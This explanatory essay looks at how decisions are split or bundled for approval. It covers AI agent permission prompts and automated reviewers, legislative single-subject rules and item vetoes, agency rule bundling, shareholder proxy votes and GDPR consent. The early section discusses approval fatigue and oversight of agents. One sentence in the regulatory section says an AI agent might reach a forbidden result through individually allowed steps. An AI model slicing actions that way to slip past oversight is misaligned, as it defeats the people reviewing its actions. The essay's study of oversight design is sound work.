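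The model also measures harm only in lost time. An agent can't unsend an email the way it can refill a shopping cart, and a check at the end comes too late to save the choir's record of people who asked for no more messages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

### Fewer requests or more care

Asking about every action gives the user the most chances to refuse, but each request then gets less attention. In Anthropic's test, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% late in one. As a rough estimate, a user asked to approve 100 actions would have about a 5% chance of catching a single harmful one that came late. If a filter let routine actions run and sent her only ten requests, she might catch the harmful action 17% of the time when it was among them. The filter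 would then do as well as asking about everything if it sent her the harmful action 5 / 17 ≈ 29% of the time.

But she still approves five out of six harmful requests. Yan's second group had a filter that picked out every case of overreach, but participants still approved 46% of them. Although they received far fewer requests than the first group, they refused no more often. Eighteen requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in longer sessions.

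Some newer products therefore let the automated reviewer refuse an action without asking the user. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Codex's ordinary settings would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those actions and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a similar reviewer, reports that only about 7% of chats now lead to an interruption.

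The user then depends on the reviewer's judgement. OpenAI's reviewer refused about 90% of test actions in which an agent had gone too far, but it checks only actions that reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that people who actually read every request may lose protection by switching to its reviewer, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

"Always allow" buttons also reduce the number of requests, but as Wang and colleagues point out, they quietly widen what the agent may do.

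Bundling steps into one plan for approval reduces the number of requests. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests they take more care over them, but a plan can include a rider, such as the deletion of the choir's old account. If the agent asks about each step instead, the user can refuse the deletion alone, but she may have stopped reading the requests by the time it comes up. This loss of attention also makes slicing more effective, because a user who is asked about a customer database one table at a time may be approving out of habit by the twentieth.

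## Splitting bills and ballot measures into separate decisions

The choir secretary could have kept her old account if the software had let her approve four steps of the agent's plan and refuse the fifth. Lawmakers have wanted that kind of choice since at least 98 BC, when the Romans banned laws that combined unrelated provisions. According to *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006), Roman politicians had been passing unpopular measures by attaching them to popular ones.

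Governments now split packages in three main ways. A *single-subject rule* limits each bill or ballot measure to one subject, and courts can strike down any that break it. An *item veto*, also called a line-item veto, lets an executive reject part of a bill and sign the rest. *Division of the question* means holding separate votes on the parts of a proposal, usually because a member asks for them and the presiding officer agrees.

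With an item veto, the president could strike the mining exemption, the sugar subsidy and the inspection waiver from the hospital bill, and end up 10 better off than under the old law instead of 1. Under a single-subject rule, she would still have to sign or veto the whole bill, and someone would then have to persuade a court that hospitals and mines are different subjects. Division of the question would let legislators vote on the mining exemption separately, but if most of them wanted it, it would still reach her in the same bill.

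### Where the devices apply

More than 40 US states have some form of single-subject rule for legislation. According to Marshfield's *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (2026), 18 of the 24 states that let citizens propose laws by petition also apply such a rule to those proposals.

Marshfield read the records of 63 debates at state constitutional conventions to find out what problem single-subject rules were meant to solve. In the mid-nineteenth century, state legislatures spent much of their time on laws for particular people, companies or towns, such as those granting divorces or company charters. These made up an estimated 90% of the laws that Indiana passed in 1849 and 1850. Legislators traded votes on one another's local favours, and nobody could easily find a law with a vague title among thousands of others. New Jersey adopted the first general single-subject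 rule in 1844. In 1912, Ohio became the first state to extend the rule to citizens' proposals, but its convention never discussed whether the rule suited them.

The item veto is about as common. Either 43 or 44 governors have one, depending on the count, and most can use it only on spending bills.

Division of the question is more limited in the US Congress. A member of the House can demand separate votes on the parts of some motions and amendments if each part makes sense alone, but nobody can divide the vote on final passage of a bill.

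In 2017, after years of complaints about budget bills that changed dozens of unrelated laws, Canada's House of Commons gave its Speaker the power to divide votes on government bills. If a bill changes more than one law and its provisions have no common element, the Speaker can group the clauses by theme and hold a separate vote on each group. The Speaker used this power in June 2025 on a bill that combined freer trade between provinces with faster approval of large projects. The Bloc Québécois voted for the first part and against the second, and both passed.

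The Canadian rule doesn't apply to a bill whose main purpose is to carry out the budget, if everything in the bill was in the budget announcement. So a government can keep an unrelated measure in the package by announcing it on budget day. That at least gives members earlier notice than House members had of the phone-records clause.

### The federal item veto

Congress tried to give the president an item veto with the Line Item Veto Act of 1996. After signing a bill, the president had five days to cancel individual spending items and certain narrow tax breaks. Congress could restore them by passing a new law, which the president could veto. President Bill Clinton cancelled 82 items in 1997, and Congress restored 38 of them over his veto.

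New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers were among those who sued over two of the cancelled items. One would have spared New York from repaying federal health-care money, and the other was a tax break that helped farmers' cooperatives buy food-processing plants. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act 6–3. The Constitution allows a president to sign a bill or return it to Congress. The majority held that cancelling part of a bill after signing it amounts to changing a law, which the president can't do alone.

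In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that Congress could lawfully have given the president the same choices by passing every item as a separate bill. That might have been practical in the eighteenth century, but a modern budget would need thousands of bills. Under the ruling, Congress could still split its packages itself, but it could not let the president do so in this way.

### Why judges can't agree on what one subject is

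A single-subject rule works only if judges can tell one subject from two. *The Single-Subject Rule* (Briffault, 2019) concludes that neither courts nor scholars have found a clear and consistent definition of "subject." Any two provisions belong to the same subject if it is broad enough, and any provision can be broken into several narrower ones. A Montana court noted that a proposal to "improve Montana's government" could rewrite nearly the whole state constitution and still have one subject.

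In 2004, 78% of Louisiana voters approved a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage and civil unions. Within three weeks, a trial court struck it down because the court considered the two to be separate subjects. The state supreme court ruled that they were a single subject and reinstated the amendment. More recently, Missouri judges allowed Amendment 3 to combine abortion with gender transition care.

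Gilbert proposes asking how each provision got its votes instead of relying on dictionary definitions. His example is a ten-member legislature in which three members sit on the committee that controls two measures.

| | Measure A | Measure B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three committee members | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| Each of the other seven members | +5 | −4 | +1 |

Everyone likes A, but B would lose 7 to 3 on its own. The committee puts both into one bill that the others can't amend, and the bill passes unanimously. B is a rider because the seven members who dislike it got nothing in return for accepting it, since the committee would have sent them A anyway. In the earlier logroll, by contrast, Ana accepted the harbour because Ben accepted her bridge.

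Gilbert argues that courts should allow logrolls and strike down riders, since a logroll always leaves a majority better off and a rider always leaves a majority worse off. But he uses different baselines, comparing the logroll with passing nothing and the rider with passing A alone. All ten members are better off with the rider than if nothing had passed.

Gilbert's test is whether each provision would win a separate vote if all the legislators kept their promises. The bridge would pass because Ben promised to support it, but measure B would not. To apply the test, a judge has to know what the legislators promised. If the committee had refused to release A until the others agreed to accept B, Gilbert would count the result as a logroll, even though the bill, the votes, and everyone's gains and losses would be the same.

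Ballot measures are harder still, since millions of voters can't exchange promises and judges don't know what each voter wants. Marshfield finds that strict courts instead ask whether a reasonable voter might support one part of a measure and oppose another. One can nearly always imagine such a voter. In 2006, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a proposed ban on dog racing partly on these grounds, because the measure combined an end to racing licences with new criminal penalties.

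A vague test leaves room for judges' own opinions. The economist John Matsusaka and the law professor Richard Hasen examined 765 judicial votes in 154 single-subject cases from 1997 to 2006 and summarised the results in *Judges' Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011). They assumed that Democratic judges would agree with liberal measures and Republican judges with conservative ones. The table gives the share of votes to uphold a measure.

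| | Judge probably agreed with the measure | Judge probably disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| States with lenient courts (California, Washington) | 88.3% | 80.6% |
| States with strict courts (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83.2% | 41.1% |

In states that enforce the single-subject rule leniently, judges were about eight percentage points more likely to uphold a ballot measure when their party suggested they would favor it than when it suggested they would oppose it. In strict states, the gap was 42 points. It remained after Matsusaka and Hasen adjusted for factors such as the measure's length and how soon the judge faced election. But party is a crude guide to a judge's opinions, and five states are too few to show that strict enforcement caused the difference. Judges also respond to what is in a measure. When another researcher had people count the subjects in a set of ballot measures, judges were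 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the measure with the highest count than in the one with the lowest.

The usual penalty makes mistakes more damaging, because many courts strike down the whole law, including parts nobody objected to. Illinois judges had to dismiss a gunrunning charge in 1999 because the law it was based on also dealt with other subjects. Some courts remove only the offending part, but they then have to decide which part that is.

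Marshfield wants courts to be lenient with measures on general policy and strict with those that benefit particular people or places. He also suggests that judges divide a ballot measure into separate questions instead of striking it down. Voters would still get to decide, but judges would have to work out where to divide the measure, and a bad division could separate the hiring of new teachers from the tax that pays for them.

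### How an item veto changes the bargain

An item veto doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a single subject, because the executive can strike any item she dislikes. But legislators know this when they write the bill, so they may leave out items that both sides would have accepted as a package.

In *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation*, Fox and Polborn (2022) model this with two parties, Left and Right, and five possible projects. One is a *universal project*, which benefits each party by *u*. Each party also has a "good" project and a "bad" project. A good project benefits its own party by *B* and harms the other by 1 − *B*, where *B* is more than a half, so the gain exceeds the loss. A bad project benefits its own party by *b* and harms the other by 1 − *b*, where *b* is less than a half. If *B* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.8, a good project gives its own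 party 0.8 and the other −0.2, a bad project gives its own party 0.4 and the other −0.6, and the universal project gives each party 0.8.

| Project | Value to Left | Value to Right |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Left's good project | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Left's bad project | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Right's good project | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Right's bad project | −0.6 | +0.4 |

Suppose Left controls the legislature and Right holds the executive. With an all-or-nothing veto, Left sends a bill with the universal project and both of its own projects. Left gains 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0, while Right gets 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0. Right is no worse off than if it had refused, and by assumption it signs in that case.

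With an item veto, Right would strike both of Left's projects and keep the universal one. Left doesn't offer a fair exchange, in which each party gets its good project, because Right would keep its own project and strike Left's. Only the universal project passes.

| Rule | What passes | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing veto | Universal project and both of Left's | 2.0 | 0 |
| Item veto | Universal project | 0.8 | 0.8 |
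| Fair exchange | Universal project and both good projects | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The item veto protects Right, but the parties' combined total falls from 2.0 to 1.6. If the parties take turns controlling the legislature, each averages 1.0 under the all-or-nothing veto and 0.8 under the item veto. Both would rather have the fair exchange every time.

Under the all-or-nothing veto, a more valuable universal project can make Right worse off. If the project were worth 0.79 to each party instead of 0.8, Right would refuse Left's bill. Left's best offer would then also include Right's good project, giving Left 1.79 and Right 0.79. At 0.8, Left can leave out Right's project, and Right gains nothing. Must-pass bills carry riders for a similar reason.

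Fox and Polborn propose an *alternating item veto* that makes the fair exchange possible. After the executive strikes some items, the legislature may strike some of what remains, and they take turns until one side strikes nothing or no items are left. If Left proposes the fair exchange and Right strikes Left's good project, Left will strike Right's, and both end up with 0.8 instead of 1.4. Right therefore leaves the bill alone. If Left adds its bad project to the exchange, Right strikes only that. If Left includes only its own projects, Right strikes them all, so the fair exchange is the best Left can do.

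No government is known to use exactly this rule. In Colombia, Panama and Paraguay, what remains after an item veto takes effect only if the legislature approves it, so legislators can respond once but can't strike items of their own. In this example, that would not be enough to protect the fair exchange. If Right struck Left's good project, Left would accept the remainder, worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to it, rather than get nothing. Left could avoid this by putting the two good projects in a separate bill, because it would then reject what remained if Right struck Left's project.

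These rules also depend on what counts as an item. If the legislature can write the whole bill as one item, the item veto becomes an all-or-nothing veto. An executive who can strike single words or digits can write new law. In 2023, Governor Tony Evers of Wisconsin struck two digits and a hyphen from a reference to the 2024–25 school year, so that annual increases in school funding limits would continue until 2425. The state's supreme court upheld the veto 4–3 in 2025.

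### When the same parties bargain every year

The ranking of the rules can change when the parties expect to meet again. Suppose they face the same five projects every year and each party has an even chance of controlling the legislature. In half of all years, the party that controls the legislature also holds the executive. It then faces no veto and can take 2.0, leaving the other party with 0.

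The parties could agree to pass the fair exchange every year, whoever is in power, for 1.4 each. A party in full control would gain 0.6 by breaking the agreement. If the other party then never cooperates again, both sides get only the average payoff *W* that the veto rule gives them without cooperation. The agreement holds if a party values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, where

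δ ≥ 0.6 / (2.0 − *W*)

| Rule | Average payoff without cooperation (*W*) | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing veto | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Item veto | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Alternating item veto | 1.2 | 0.75 |

Parties that don't cooperate do best under the alternating item veto. A party that breaks an agreement therefore has less to lose under this rule, which makes cooperation hardest to sustain. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.57, the parties can reach a payoff of 1.4 a year only under the item veto.

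This result depends on an even balance of power and on election outcomes that aren't affected by what the parties build. A party that expects to stay in control has less reason to cooperate. The example also shows only that cooperation is possible, because the parties could still fail to trust each other.

### The item veto and state spending

Supporters of the item veto in the 1980s and 1990s expected it to cut spending, but most studies of US states have found little effect. Two studies from 1988, by Douglas Holtz-Eakin and David Nice, found no long-term effect on the size of state budgets. Some evidence suggests that the item veto modestly changes what states spend money on, and a 1993 study by James Dearden and Thomas Husted found that it moves spending somewhat closer to the governor's proposals. In a 2018 review of the research, James Douglas called the item veto "a rather weak tool"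 for controlling spending.

One possible explanation follows from the model. If Left and Right don't cooperate, the item veto reduces the number of projects from three to one whenever different parties hold the two branches. If they do cooperate, they build the universal project and both good ones with or without the item veto, so it saves nothing. Fox and Polborn show that the item veto can even raise spending by allowing parties to cooperate when they otherwise would not.

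Brown (2012), in *The Item Veto's Sting*, argues that the item veto may have large effects that budget totals don't reveal. Brown simulated bargaining between a governor and a legislature, setting their preferences on each issue at random. An item veto made the governor better off in 50.5% of trials when a bill covered two issues and in 75.3% when it covered three. With two issues, the item veto raised the governor's average gain from bargaining by 38% and reduced the legislature's by 22%.

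These results come from simulations, not records of what governors achieved. Real politicians' views on different issues tend to be correlated, but Brown repeated the two-issue test with positions estimated from the voting records of members of Congress and got similar results. The simulated legislature also bundled issues at random. A legislature that chose its bundles carefully would probably gain more from them, and so lose more to an item veto.

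Brown gives two reasons why such effects could be hard to find in real budgets. First, legislators who expect a veto leave the item out, so there is nothing to count. Second, by Brown's count, all but four states have an item veto, a single-subject rule or both, so comparing states with and without an item veto mostly means comparing two ways of splitting bills. A simpler reason is that an item veto gives governors more of what they want, and some governors want to spend more.

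### The case for keeping packages together

Separate majority votes don't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who would lose her home to a new road has the same single vote as someone who would save a minute on the way to work. Trading votes lets people give way on issues that matter little to them in return for support on issues that matter a lot.

Neither Ana's bridge nor Ben's harbour could pass alone, but together they bring a total gain of 2, because Ana and Ben gain more than Cleo loses. A strict single-subject rule would have prevented that gain. But if Cleo lost 4 from each project instead of 2, Ana and Ben would still pass the package, and it would bring a total loss of 2.

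Cleo might prevent this by making Ben a better offer. Ben gains 3 from the package and Cleo would lose 8, so both could benefit from a deal in which she supports something else he wants. Gilbert therefore expects logrolls to do more harm where bargaining is difficult, for example because time is short or the losers have nothing to offer. He thinks logrolls are beneficial on the whole, but concedes that theory can't settle the matter. Legislators may also trade votes to please interest groups at the expense of their own constituents.

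A ban on packages would not end vote trading either. Ana and Ben could promise to support each other's projects in separate bills. This would be riskier for whoever's bill is voted on second, and it would hide the deal from the public, who would see two seemingly unrelated votes instead of one bill containing both projects.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein gave a more general argument for linking decisions in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). Suppose two towns must decide on 100 joint projects. Each project is equally likely to be worth 2, 1, −1 or −2 to each town, and only that town knows which. They build a project if both want it, drop it if neither does, and toss a coin if they disagree. The towns' combined gain from all 100 projects is 75 on average.

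The towns could do better by letting the one that cares more have its way, but if they take each project separately, both will always claim to care a great deal. Jackson and Sonnenschein propose that each town rate all 100 projects together and use each of the four values exactly 25 times. A town that exaggerates its interest in one project must understate its interest in another, so it does best to stay close to the truth. The total gain rises to nearly 87.5, the most the towns could achieve if they knew each other's real values. With more projects, the average gain per project comes even closer to the ideal.

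The method assumes that everyone knows how often each value should occur and that the projects are independent. Under this method, the towns say how much they care about every project, whereas the president must accept or reject the hospital bill as a whole and cannot show how much she dislikes the mining exemption. The result therefore supports letting approvers trade one item against another, but it does not support letting a proposer choose the trade for them.

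### How proposers can use splitting

Proposers can also gain from separate votes. Câmara and Eguia's slicing model shows this in theory, and Congress demonstrated it in 1850. Senator Henry Clay wanted to settle the dispute over slavery in the land the United States had taken from Mexico. A committee he chaired put the main parts of the settlement into one bill. The bill would have admitted California as a free state, set up governments for New Mexico and Utah without banning slavery there, and settled the boundary and debts of Texas.

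Clay expected each side to accept the parts it disliked for the sake of the rest. But opponents of different parts joined forces, and on 31 July the Senate removed one piece after another until only Utah was left. Senator Stephen Douglas then brought the pieces back as separate bills. Only a handful of senators supported every part. A small group who wanted a settlement voted with the North on some bills and with the South on others, which gave each bill a majority. California's admission passed the Senate by 34 to 18. The Fugitive Slave Act, always a separate bill, passed by 27 to 12, with many Northern senators not voting.

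President Zachary Taylor, who had opposed Clay's plan, died three weeks before the package failed, so his death alone can't explain why the parts succeeded, though his successor's support for them helped. The method also involved some bundling, because the House of Representatives rejoined the Texas and New Mexico bills and passed them by 108 to 97. Whether this was a good use of agenda power depends partly on who counts as an approver. Enslaved people, who had the most to lose from the Fugitive Slave Act, had no vote on any version.

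A proposer can also split a package for one group of approvers and recombine it for another. In April 2024, the House voted separately on aid to Ukraine, aid to Israel, aid to Taiwan and its neighbours, and a fourth bill that included a forced sale of TikTok. Aid to Ukraine passed by 311 to 112, although more Republicans opposed it than supported it, and the other bills passed by larger margins with different supporters. Under a rule adopted beforehand, the House then sent all four to the Senate as one bill. Senators therefore had to vote on the whole package, which passed by 79 to 18.

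Government agencies also choose whether to combine or split regulations. In *Regulatory Bundling*, Nou and Stiglitz (2019) describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency first planned to regulate greenhouse gases through a single rule. After a change of president, it issued four: a finding that the gases endangered the public, standards for cars, and two rules on permits for power plants and other fixed sources.

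Agencies may also split a rule to avoid scrutiny. The White House has usually reserved its most demanding review for rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. A rule that costs $180 million a year could avoid that review if the agency issued it as two rules costing $90 million each. Nou and Stiglitz raise this possibility but don't estimate how often it happens. Similarly, an AI agent might reach a forbidden result through steps that its instructions allow.

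Other controls encourage bundling. In 2017, President Trump ordered agencies to repeal two regulations for every significant new one. An agency with ten new requirements would have to repeal 20 old rules if it issued them separately, but only two if it put them all in one rule. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, and Trump issued a new one in 2025 that raised the number of repeals to ten. Bundling may lead an agency to lose more later, because once it runs out of minor rules to repeal, it has to start repealing large ones.

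Bundles can also fail in court. The US workplace safety agency used to regulate one substance at a time, but in 1989 it set limits for 428 air contaminants in a single rule. A court struck down the whole rule, and the agency later could not bring back any of the limits.

Nou and Stiglitz studied how common bundling is in rules published between 2000 and 2017 by counting each rule's subject labels, which agencies must choose from a standard list. The average number of labels rose over the period. The count measures how many topics a rule touches, not how important it is. A rule on waste from making dyes had 26 labels, while the Clean Power Plan, a major attempt to cut carbon emissions from power plants, had five.

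Agencies also listed more subjects in final rules than in the drafts they published for comment. They may have added some of them in response to public comments. But a subject that first appears in the final rule can take effect before the public has had a chance to object, unless a court finds that it strays too far from the draft.

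## Separate votes for shareholders and separate consent for data use

Companies also put packages to a vote. Most shareholders don't attend the annual meeting. They use a *proxy card* to tell the company how to vote their shares, and management writes the card and most of the proposals on it.

In the 1980s, managers of many US companies asked shareholders to accept a new share structure that gave the managers voting control, and put a cash dividend in the same proposal. Shareholders generally said yes. *Quieting the Shareholders' Voice* (Cox, Ferri and colleagues, 2016) argues that if shareholders had wanted both changes, managers would not have needed to combine them. Giving up votes for cash could still be a fair trade, but the law professor Jeffrey Gordon pointed out that managers who already own many shares need the votes of only a minority of the other shares. If managers hold 30% of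 the shares and a proposal needs half, they need another 20%, which is about 29% of the shares they don't own.

### One box for each matter

In 1992, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these votes, adopted a rule against such packages. Under Rule 14a-4(a)(3), a proxy card must "identify clearly and impartially each separate matter" that shareholders will vote on. A companion rule requires the card to have boxes for shareholders to approve, reject or abstain on each matter. The SEC wanted to stop companies from forcing shareholders to accept unwanted items, and also to let shareholders tell the board what they thought of each item.

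Like a single-subject rule, this rule depends on what counts as a single matter. In *Koppel v. 4987 Corp.* (1999), a shareholder wanted his company to sell a building but objected to how it planned to share out the proceeds, and the proxy card gave him only one vote covering both. A federal appeals court read the rule as favouring more voting items over fewer and let him sue, but he later lost before a jury.

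### Greenlight v. Apple

In early 2013, the hedge fund Greenlight Capital proposed that Apple pass some of its large cash reserves on to shareholders by issuing preferred shares that would pay a dividend indefinitely. Apple's board could have done this without shareholder approval, because the company's charter gave it "blank check" authority to create preferred shares on terms of its choosing. The board rejected the plan and asked shareholders to remove that authority from the charter.

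Apple put this change in a single proposal with three others. One would help introduce majority voting, which requires a director to win more than half the votes cast, even if unopposed. Another would give Apple's shares a nominal face value, called a par value. The last would tidy up obsolete wording. Greenlight supported other parts of the package but wanted to keep the board's authority to issue preferred shares, so it sued.

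Investors often welcome limits on blank-check authority because boards have used it to fend off takeovers. Apple therefore argued that the whole package favoured shareholders. It also said that the only matter to vote on was whether to amend the charter, that other companies grouped amendments in the same way, and that the SEC had not objected.

On 22 February, Judge Richard Sullivan rejected these arguments and barred the vote until he could decide the full case. As Cox and colleagues explain, he held that the rule applies whether or not a package is good for shareholders. They must be able to express a view on each matter, and they may disagree about what is good for them.

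Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had called the lawsuit a "silly sideshow". Apple dropped the proposal from its annual meeting the following week, and Greenlight withdrew the suit, as iClarified's *Greenlight Drops Lawsuit Against Apple After Achieving Desired Result* (2013) reports. A year later Apple put the preferred shares, majority voting and the par value to separate votes, and shareholders approved all three. Apple had greatly increased its payouts in the meantime, so the result doesn't show how shareholders would have voted in 2013. But it suggests that a company may bundle items for convenience and not because it expects one to fail.

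### What counts as one matter

Later SEC staff guidance, *Exchange Act Rule 14a-4(a)(3)* (2014), allows companies to hold one vote on matters that are "inextricably intertwined". In its example, holders of preferred shares accept a lower dividend in exchange for a later repayment date. Each change is made solely in return for the other, so approving only one would break the bargain. But two terms don't count as one matter just because a company negotiated them together.

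The 2014 guidance also lets a company add any number of immaterial changes to one material change. A change is likely to be material if it substantively affects shareholders' rights. A company could combine a new par value with a switch to annual elections for all its directors, but letting holders of 40% of the shares call a special meeting would need a separate vote. Even an immaterial change needs its own vote if management has reason to believe shareholders want a separate say on it.

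This is looser than the Apple ruling. Judge Sullivan thought that adding technical changes to one material change would still appear to break the letter of the rule, and that a par value might itself be material. The staff also exempted plans that pay employees in shares, so a single vote can cover enlarging such a plan, raising the limit on an employee's pay, adding a new kind of award and extending the plan's life.

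Voting on each proposal separately doesn't always let shareholders approve one and reject another. The SEC's *Exchange Act Rule 14a-4(a)(3)* (2015), which covers mergers, requires separate votes on material changes to the buying company's charter. But the companies may make the merger conditional on shareholders approving those changes, as long as they disclose the condition clearly.

Suppose a merger is worth 10 to a shareholder, and a charter change that makes directors harder to remove leaves her 4 worse off. If the merger depends on the change, she gets 0 by rejecting the change and 6 by approving both. She therefore votes for both, as she would have if they had been a single proposal. The board may then interpret her vote for the charter change as support for the change itself. For this reason, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Ehud Kamar consider the separate-vote rule too weak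 to prevent bundling.

Staff guidance from 2016, according to PwC's copy, also requires a company to name the specific action on the proxy card. A company that wants permission to issue more shares, for example, can't describe this as "a proposal to amend our articles of incorporation".

### How often companies bundle

Cox and colleagues looked for bundles in management proposals at large and medium-sized US companies from 2003 to 2012. They left out mergers and pay plans and focused on proposals where bundling seemed likely. Most of these would make various changes to a company's charter or bylaws. The rest would *declassify* the board, so that all directors stand for election every year instead of a few at a time. They read 1,349 proposals and counted bundles under four definitions.

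| What the proposal contained | Number | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| More than one item | 388 | 28.8% |
| More than one item, at least one of them material | 317 | 23.5% |
| At least two material items | 252 | 18.7% |
| More than one item, including a material one that weakened shareholders' rights | 84 | 6.2% |

The researchers call violations of the rule pervasive, but they chose proposals that were likely to contain bundles, so the table doesn't show how often companies bundle in general. Some bundles also combined changes that belong together. In 92 cases, a company proposed both to declassify its board and to let shareholders remove directors without cause. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, generally requires the second change once a company has made the first. Without those 92 cases, at least 160 proposals with two or more material items would remain, about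 12% of the sample.

The study also counted 148 items that weakened shareholders' rights, and 55 of them shared a proposal with an item that strengthened those rights. The most common harmful item protected directors and officers from personal liability.

On average, only 4.2% of votes went against bundles, rising to 13.6% for the 84 that included a harmful item. Many large investors follow the advice of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which generally judges a bundle by its net effect. ISS advised against 31 of the 84; 25.7% of votes on those went against management, and seven failed. When ISS recommended a yes vote on a bundle with a harmful item, an average of 6.1% of votes went against it.

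In 2011, the biotechnology company Life Technologies combined annual elections for directors with two changes that ISS disliked in a single proposal. One restricted where shareholders could sue the company, and the other might have helped it resist a takeover. ISS recommended a yes vote because it valued the annual elections more, and only 0.7% of votes went against the proposal. ISS would probably have opposed the other two changes if they had been proposed on their own.

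The case fits the theory of riders, but the study can't show how many votes bundling changed, because it doesn't report results for the same items on their own. A better test would compare votes on nearly identical restrictions on lawsuits, some presented alone and some in bundles. But managers might bundle the restrictions they expected shareholders to reject on their own. Comparing proposals from before and after the Apple ruling could help with this, if the ruling made companies split packages they would otherwise have kept together.

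### One box for several omitted proposals

Shareholders can write proposals too. A long-standing rule, 14a-8, requires companies to include eligible ones in the materials they send out before a meeting. On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish that rule and leave inclusion to state law and companies' own rules (SEC, 2026).

The SEC's proposed change would affect separate voting because the 1992 rule lets a proxy card omit any matter on which the company has *discretionary authority*, meaning that the company can vote a shareholder's proxy as it sees fit. The change would make this authority easier to get for proposals that shareholders raise at a meeting but that the company has left out of its materials.

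Under the conditions described in WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the company would have to briefly describe each omitted proposal, say how it intended to vote, and put a box on the card that shareholders could tick to stop it from voting their shares. One box could cover all the omitted proposals.

Suppose a company omits five proposals, and a shareholder is happy for it to vote her shares on four of them. To stop it from voting on the fifth, she has to tick a box that withdraws her permission for all five. Ticking the box wouldn't cast a vote in favour of the fifth, and leaving it blank would let the company vote her shares on all five. Companies could add more boxes voluntarily. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists a separate box for each proposal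 among the alternatives to its plan.

### Consent under the GDPR

European data protection law applies the idea of separate decisions to people who have no vote and often little interest in the question. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, an organisation needs a legal ground to use personal data. One ground is consent, and another is that the organisation needs the data to carry out a contract, as when a seller needs an address to deliver a parcel.

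Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear action. Under Article 7, if a written declaration also covers other matters, the request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from them, so a company can't hide it in its terms of sale. Article 7 also requires authorities judging whether consent is free to take "utmost account" of whether a company made its service conditional on consent to uses of data that the service doesn't need.

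The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained these rules in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*. A company that uses data for several purposes should let people choose which ones they accept. In one example, a retailer asks customers for a single consent to email them marketing and share their details with other companies in its group. The consent is invalid because it covers two separate purposes. The guidelines also say that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague.

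Suppose a cinema chain's app has one box, labelled "I agree to the use of my data for offers, location services and partner advertising". A customer values the three uses as follows.

| Purpose | Value to her | Her choice with three boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Email her about new films | +4 | Yes |
| Use her phone's location to suggest a nearby cinema | +1 | Yes |
| Give her purchase history to advertisers | −3 | No |

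Suppose an app asks a user to consent to three uses of her data, which she values at 4, 1 and −3. If one box covers all three, she ticks it because the total is 2. If each use has its own box, she refuses the third and ends up with 5. The app should leave each box empty until she ticks it, because the EU's highest court ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent.

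The app doesn't need her consent to charge her card for a ticket, since it can't sell her one otherwise. But if it refused to sell tickets to anyone who left the advertising box empty, the ticket would serve the same purpose as the hospital funding in the president's bill. A customer who valued the ticket at 10 would accept a lot of advertising to get it.

Three boxes are enough here because the law requires separate consent for each purpose, not for each technical step. The chain doesn't need one box for storing her email address and another for sending the message. It could still divide its requests to its own advantage, for example by asking about one advertiser at a time so that each request looked trivial.

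Companies have also tried to charge people for refusing consent. In 2023, Meta began offering European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a subscription. The European Data Protection Board said in April 2024 that large platforms offering only those two options would usually not get valid consent. It suggested adding a free version with less intrusive advertising.

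### Experiments on consent banners

Most people encounter these rules in the banners that ask about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. A separate EU law requires consent for most cookies and uses the GDPR's definition of consent.

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the cookie banner on a German shopping site in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors were more likely to accept tracking when given a yes-or-no choice than when asked to allow each category of cookie or each company individually. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to tracking by outside companies if sites asked about each purpose and left every box unticked by default.

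Some of that fall in consent reflects effort and not a considered refusal, because visitors who wanted to allow everything had to click more often when the choices were separate, and many visitors ignore banners altogether. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a single button gets consent people would otherwise withhold. The same problem affects a smaller experiment, with 40 people, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020). Showing detailed choices on a banner's first page cut consent by 8 to 20 percentage points, while removing the "reject" button from that page raised it by 22 or 23.

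To find out whether separate choices improve decisions, researchers have to ask people what they wanted. Machuletz and Böhme (2020) came closer to this in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, an experiment with 150 university students in two countries. Some students saw a consent banner listing one purpose, and others saw a banner listing three. The number of purposes made no significant difference to the students' decisions or to what they thought of the banner.

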